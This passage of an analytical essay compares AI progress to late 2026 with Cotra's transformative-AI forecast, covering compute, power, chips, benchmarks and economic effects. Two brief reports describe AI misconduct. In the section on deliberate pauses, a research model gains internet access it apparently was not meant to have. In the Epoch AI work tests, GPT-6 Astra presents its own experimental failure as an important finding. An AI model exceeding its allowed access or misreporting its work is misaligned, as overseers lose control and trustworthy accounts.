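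Companies have so far added power fast enough to keep up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, will reach almost 2.3 GW in 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months after that, a site would pass 6 GW in 2029. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, as Google has done.

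Bigger data centres take longer to build, which led Epoch AI to predict that growth in computing power would slow. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated one to three years for a site of more than 1 GW. A company building on that scale must commit money before it knows how well its next model will sell. The article gave Meta's Hyperion site as an example and put its completion in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028.

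Connecting a data center to the grid often takes longer than building it. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power stations have recently waited an average of five years to connect. Developers can avoid part of the wait by building their own gas or solar plants, most of which take less than two years. Epoch AI calculated that if developers had to pay for all the new power themselves, it would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030. Some delays have already happened. In October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as quoted in Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*.

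The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Using 1,000 terawatt-hours a year means drawing 114 GW on average, so a 6 GW training run would use about 5% of data centres' power while it lasted. The IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to hold back growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, and they won't build all of them.

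Limits on power have therefore delayed particular sites but have not yet stopped overall growth. They are more likely to slow training later, because a training run in 2030 would need as much power as a large city, supplied at one site or split across a few.

### The three parts of an AI chip

An AI chip needs three scarce things. The first is a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes these in its most advanced factories. The second is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the die from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. The third is advanced packaging, in which TSMC mounts the die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips.

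Chip packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. That is growth of about 120% a year, faster than the 30% to 100% that Epoch AI had projected in 2024.

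Memory then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. All three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and big customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

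Logic dies were easier to get. The four designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced production in 2025, so they could take more by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. This will become harder as AI's share grows and new chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to the most advanced process. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

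Despite these shortages, supply has kept growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, though Epoch AI notes that it grew about sixfold in 2023. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing power as in the second quarter.

Demand has grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens customers want was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, since it comes from indirect signs such as Google's traffic. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in 2026, by Epoch AI's figures, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and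 outages. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the cost of a FLOP may still have fallen. Even so, Cotra's model has prices falling smoothly and doesn't allow for scarcity to push them up.

#### Export controls

American export controls restrict who can buy AI chips and the memory they need. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million stacks of memory to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new rules banned those sales. American chip designers used nearly all the world's supply of this memory in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

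The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers and slightly eased the memory shortage for American ones. Karnofsky and Cotra were forecasting when anyone would build TAI, and American companies have the most computing power, so the controls should have had little effect on that date.

### How large could a run be by 2030?

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow by 2030. The last column compares the estimates with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

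| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 times |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 times |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

Latency, the time data takes to pass through a model's layers in sequence, limits how much training fits into a given period. Developers train on many pieces of text at once, in a batch, but beyond a certain size a bigger batch teaches the model little more. Batches must also be processed one after another, so a run of limited length has time for only so many. Today's models are far from this limit, but it would affect the kind of run Cotra imagined. Her medium-horizon requirement, with algorithmic gains capped at 100 times,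 is 3 × 10³² FLOP. That is three times the top of Epoch AI's range, so training such a model in under a year would require faster connections between chips or much larger batches.

Taking these limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. If algorithms improve threefold every year from 2020, such a run would equal about 1.2 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 40% of Cotra's medium-horizon median requirement, and less than another year of progress at the same rate would make up the difference. On these estimates, physical limits alone wouldn't stop developers from reaching that requirement soon after 2030.

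Evidence since 2024 supports the estimate for chips. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5 times a year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs nearly 20 million, which a company with even a modest share of that stock would have. But the order of the limits may have been wrong, because the memory shortage and rising rental prices suggest that chips were a tighter constraint than power in 2026.

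The large sites scheduled for 2028 come fairly close to what such a run requires. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s at the start of that year. It could perform just under 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 300 days if it ran at 40% of its theoretical speed and used the less precise arithmetic. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a site with about two and a half times as much computing power, and the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

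No training run is known to have used all the computing capacity already available for one. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about eight times as much as was used to train Grok 4. So if Grok 4 still holds the record for training compute, a shortage of chips is unlikely to have made a larger run impossible. Companies have chosen to use their chips for other work, partly because chips are scarce and those used in a giant training run can't serve paying users at the same time.

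### Can companies keep paying for it?

Companies' spending on AI appears to have passed Cotra's limit of 1% of American GDP. Worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI.

Capital spending covers equipment that many companies will use for several years and for every purpose, whereas Cotra's limit, now a little over $300 billion, applies to the cost of one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a 6 GW site would cost about $260 billion. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the measured rate, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that needs such a site would cost only about $27 billion, because the owner could use the equipment for other work before and after.

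The long-term commitments are larger still and even harder to compare. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the same five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or raise money from investors. The largest AI developers also plan to spend far more on projects than they earn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

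Chip supply could start to slow AI down in a few years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double each year, which would take it from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of American GDP. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

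Cotra's forecast has a similar shape, but its growth in spending slows from 2025. That was at least a couple of years too early for total spending on computation, but money still looks like the limit most likely to end the current rate of growth. Slower growth wouldn't stop progress, since even constant spending would keep adding chips and developers could still find better algorithms.

### Deliberate pauses

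In 2026 developers also began to delay training deliberately, which calculations based on chip or electricity supply would not predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

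Anthropic's pause is longer but narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research is continuing. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That figure comes from a model, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime and its competitors haven't stopped.

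## How did AI capabilities to the end of 2026 compare with expectations?

Cotra's biological anchors model does not forecast what AI will be able to do before TAI arrives. In 2022 Cotra wrote that she was unsure what her framework implied for the near term, because she had based it on the brain rather than on the abilities of existing models. She compared the problem to guessing how well a mouse could program if people had bred it to write code. Davidson deliberately left AI's abilities out of his forecast. Of Karnofsky's three sources, only the survey of AI researchers included dates for particular tasks.

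Cotra didn't forecast near-term achievements, but she said she would probably have deferred to superforecasters and similar people on them. The forecasts such people made in 2021 are therefore a reasonable substitute. Most of them are about benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three friends whose views had shaped Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

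| Benchmark | What it tests | Predicted for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

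The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to almost double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. The results for both MATH and MMLU fell outside their 90% intervals. Their median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, which had seemed high to Steinhardt, but AI nearly reached that score three years early.

The first miss looks worse than it was because the forecasts came due on the day Google published Minerva, which raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. One day earlier, the forecasts would have been too high. But later scores stayed far above what the forecasters expected. They forecast 21% for June 2023, and the best score was 69.6%. A similar question, Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed at the start of 2025 with an answer of 94.8%.

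The forecasters had some excuses. The average prize was about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, which worked without that limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% in *2026*. Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, though nobody had recorded their predictions.

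Forecasters had not always erred in this direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) discusses forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from the platform Metaculus in 2019. An earlier analysis, from 2021, had found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected AI to progress faster than it did.

### Have forecasters caught up?

Some forecasters did much better in the contest's second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the June 2023 results with forecasts from the previous summer. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

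The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered the same benchmarks. Its superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, because they had overlooked Minerva. They later raised this estimate, but Steinhardt still judged the tournament's AI experts more accurate. The experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, which was also too low.

By 2025 the typical forecast was close to the actual result. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of that year.

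| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
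| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The forecast for FrontierMath is less remarkable than it looks in the table, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% by the time some people answered. On Cybench, many forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

These results show that a group of enthusiasts could predict benchmarks one year ahead. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Forecasters in the 2021 contest had to predict up to four years ahead, which is much harder, because a one-year forecast can mostly extend a recent trend. By 2025, forecasters also had far more data.

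Cotra came third in the survey and then made ten forecasts for 2026. She gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, so she expected about five successes. When she scored the forecasts in mid-August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted two clear successes. Claude had finished two Pokémon games, and several AI systems had got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought AI could probably also make a simple visual novel. She also thought it had met one of the 20% forecasts "in spirit", which was to write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue, but she was still unsure whether it could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper alone.

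Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Ten forecasts are too few to measure how much faster AI was progressing, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also underestimated its progress in software that year. Forecasters have therefore closed most of the gap between their benchmark predictions and the results in one year, and their remaining errors still tend to be underestimates.

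### From exam questions to open problems

The largest gains came in mathematics. High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an introduction to its set of open problems. Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of problems with known answers. A model can run code while it works and doesn't have to supply a proof, but it must submit an answer that a program can check, such as a number or a formula.

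In July 2025 the best model solved three of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 (6.3%), and most leading models solved none, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

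The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. These changes hardly affect the comparison, because even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer in 2025, three correct answers out of the other 29 would have been a score of only about 10%.

OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. That access can't explain Astra's score of 97.6%, because Astra missed only one of the 41 private problems in the new version and so must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI.

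ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, tests how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar game. Each game is a small puzzle world without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%.

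Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the same model got 62.7% on the standard setup that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. The 37-point difference comes from the software around the model. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Nearly every model failed the test in the spring, but by the autumn the best models had mostly solved it on either setup.

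In 2026 AI also began to settle questions that, unlike those in these benchmarks, had no known answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

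The largest batch was OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find just by searching. Most of the others were general proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation.

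OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6%. Companies rarely reveal such success rates. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes but not its failures. Outsiders also usually don't know what the work cost or how much a human expert steered it.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ran a controlled test with 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from a pool of 652. Each AI had to work alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other systems solved none. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this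 quality.

GPT-6 Astra did far better on research problems with short proofs. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten problems that mathematicians already knew how to prove in 12 pages or less, and 30 experts graded the answers. Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best system in the previous round had solved six or seven.

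Together the two tests show fairly clearly that by late 2026 AI could usually prove a result that a specialist could prove in a dozen pages. It rarely solved a particular famous problem on request, but attempts were so cheap that companies could try thousands. AI had taken over a substantial part of the scientific work that Karnofsky expected TAI to automate in one field, mathematics, which needs no laboratory.

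### Why do such capable models fail at easy tasks?

AI's abilities were also uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared two models that were for sale at the same time and found Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in programming. The unevenness is greater than this comparison shows, because AI can solve some hard problems but sometimes fails at easy ones.

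*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

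Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because at least one of five models had got them wrong, so their results overstate how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. The results are better evidence that the failures are inconsistent. Each of the top five models could answer at least part of every group of questions, so they mostly lacked the ability to do it every time.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with software instead of just answering questions, are also inconsistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks a model completes at least once in four attempts with the share it completes all four times. The gap was 9 to 11 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points for the next three models. On harder, "compound" versions of the tasks, all five models solved fewer tasks and became less consistent.

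Small error rates matter when a project has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes 20 steps without error only 54% of the time. Models catch some of their own errors, and in mathematics a proof checker can catch the rest. No comparable check exists for planning a wedding with 100 guests, one of the tasks that Cotra had given a 20% chance. In August she judged that AI was still far from being able to do this, and she expected poor reliability and judgement to be a serious obstacle in a project of that size.

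There was a hint of this in the 2021 contest, where AI fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark. That benchmark measured how well a model performs on images altered to cause mistakes.

### How strongly does this record point to TAI by 2036?

Davidson's prior, updated to the end of 2026, gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. How far AI's record should raise that figure depends on how much more likely the record is if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Even a very surprising result shouldn't change the figure if it was equally unlikely in both cases.

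The table shows the updated probability of TAI by 2036 under four guesses about how likely a record at least this strong was by now if TAI is *not* coming by then. All four assume that the chance was 80% if TAI is coming by then, and they start from the 4% for AGI, which is slightly low for TAI.

| Chance of this record without TAI by 2036 | Ratio | Chance of TAI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 8% |
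| 20% | 4 | 14% |
| 10% | 8 | 25% |
| 3.3% | 24 | 50% |

Samotsvety's old forecast provides a rough way to choose a row. The group gave about a 25% chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3% in 2026. The actual record is much stronger, so the group would surely have given it a lower chance. If the group also thought TAI by 2036 unlikely, its forecast mostly describes worlds without TAI by then. That suggests a ratio above three, which would raise 4% to at least 12%.

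But forecasters in 2021 were wrong about how hard the benchmarks were. The low probability they would have given to today's scores may reflect that mistake rather than a real link between high scores and TAI. Computers beat the world champions at chess in 1997 and at Go in the 2010s, and both feats required much less general ability than many people had assumed.

In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. This is a more direct reason for caution, because if high scores were a strong sign that TAI is near, the first group should have predicted them better. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that TAI is decades away if they doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities AI still lacks.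 One year of scores therefore barely helps to decide between the two views. Five years of rapid progress help more, because many people expected a late date on the grounds that AI might stall soon after GPT-3, and it didn't.

The choice of tests adds to the uncertainty, because benchmarks favour precisely specified tasks, which are the easiest for developers to train models to do. Cotra noted that she had picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. She didn't think she should raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes just because AI had reached the earlier milestones quickly.

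Ratios of two and eight both seem defensible on this evidence, so the chance of TAI by 2036 could be anywhere from 8% to 25% based on test results alone. Narrowing that range requires evidence from real work rather than tests. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted most of the benchmarks well but underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by almost half.

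## Does progress since 2022 show that AI will transform the economy?

Benchmark scores can't establish how close TAI is unless they lead to changes in the economy. The argument that they will has four steps:

1. Language models improve steadily as developers use more compute.
2. The improvement carries over from tests to paid work.
3. Firms adopt AI that can do the work.
4. Output then grows far faster than it ever has.

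Few people dispute that models improve with compute. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training runs grow, and since GPT-3, models have become more capable as this error has fallen. But there is no comparable rule for predicting which kinds of work a model can do at a given level of error, and training compute alone no longer explains recent gains. The other three steps are much less certain.

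### Does skill on tests carry over to paid work?

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI designed a test of this, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They hired 358 freelancers, bought samples of their past work, and kept 240 projects after checking them. The projects range from game development to architecture and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

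An AI agent gets the client's brief and any accompanying files, and has to deliver the finished product. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if the AI's version is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so developers can't train their models on the answers.

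In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Most failures were incomplete or below professional quality. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 automated 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each.

This is better evidence for TAI than another record in mathematics, because in 2025 anyone who thought benchmarks exaggerated AI's usefulness could point to the 2.5%. But the 41.3% counts every project equally, however much work it involved. Half the projects cost $200 or less, while the average cost was $633. If all of Fable 5.2's successes were in the cheaper half, they would be worth less than 14% of the total. The index also leaves out work that needs physical labour, conversations with other people, or a long wait to see whether it succeeded.

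Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

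The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. In the November tests, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

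Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores. Someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. Suppose, using made-up but reasonable numbers, that a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's version takes three, and fixing it takes ten hours multiplied by the share that is wrong. If 65% of the work is right, the person spends 6.5 hours on it, and if 82% is right, they spend 4.8. An AI so reliable that nobody had to check its work would save those 4.8 hours too, which is almost as much as the 5.2 hours already saved at 82%.

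Epoch AI has already dropped one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate it.

The same model completed 41% of the freelance projects in one test but none of Epoch AI's tasks in the other. The freelance projects come with a written brief and everything needed to finish them, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs to be done. The results therefore suggest that AI's skill has carried over mainly to paid work that someone else has already specified.

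An MIT study described in Fortune (2026) found a similar limit. In late 2025, AI produced work usable without edits on about 65% of tasks, but its chance of producing superior work did not exceed 50% for tasks of any length.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. But Mollick pointed out that this standard excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

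### Do people get more done with AI?

AI could raise output without finishing projects alone, by making people faster. In the best-known experiment on this, it slowed programmers down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who worked on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

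The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. In February, METR (2026) called the results unreliable because the programmers who gained most from AI had begun to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

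METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured. That is likely, but the trial doesn't show how much larger. The trial also predates the models of late 2026, so neither experiment is a good guide to how much AI helps programmers now.

Even if AI helps programmers write much more code, they may not release much more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. Programmers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. More new apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

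A standard formula shows how this can happen. If one stage takes up a share *s* of all the work and becomes *n* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/n}$$

A 180% rise in coding activity means that *n* is 2.8, and 30% more releases means that the whole process sped up by a factor of 1.3. Both figures fit if writing code was about 36% of the work. In that case, even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and test it. The calculation is crude because it treats more coding activity as faster coding.

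The formula also explains why progress could look slow and then speed up suddenly. If AI did half the work instantly, people would finish twice as much. If it did 90%, they would finish ten times as much, and if it did 99%, a hundred times. Small effects now could therefore be followed by very large ones later, if AI eventually takes over nearly every stage.

### How many firms use AI, and what has changed?

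About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Gallup's figure is higher than the Census Bureau's partly because the Bureau counts firms, so a two-person shop has the same weight as a bank.

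In most of this use, AI does only part of the task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Of those surveyed, 20% said AI had fully or almost fully taken over a task they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But even in software design, the task where AI did the most, only 10% of the people who do that work said AI handled all or nearly all of it.

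Respondents said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. People used 66% of AI's output with no more than minor edits, but they had presumably chosen tasks that AI was good at. Self-reports like these can also be very wrong, as METR's trial of programmers showed.

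Profits have changed little. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. AI may still have been useful to the other 63%. If competitors all cut their costs with the same tool, their customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices.

AI companies' own revenue has grown much faster. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. It roughly tripled each year, but $20 billion is less than 0.1% of American GDP. Revenue understates AI's value, since many people would pay more than they do. Even so, customers spend very little on AI compared with wages.

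Economists disagree about whether young people are already losing jobs to AI. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford, found no widespread displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the total number employed had not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects.

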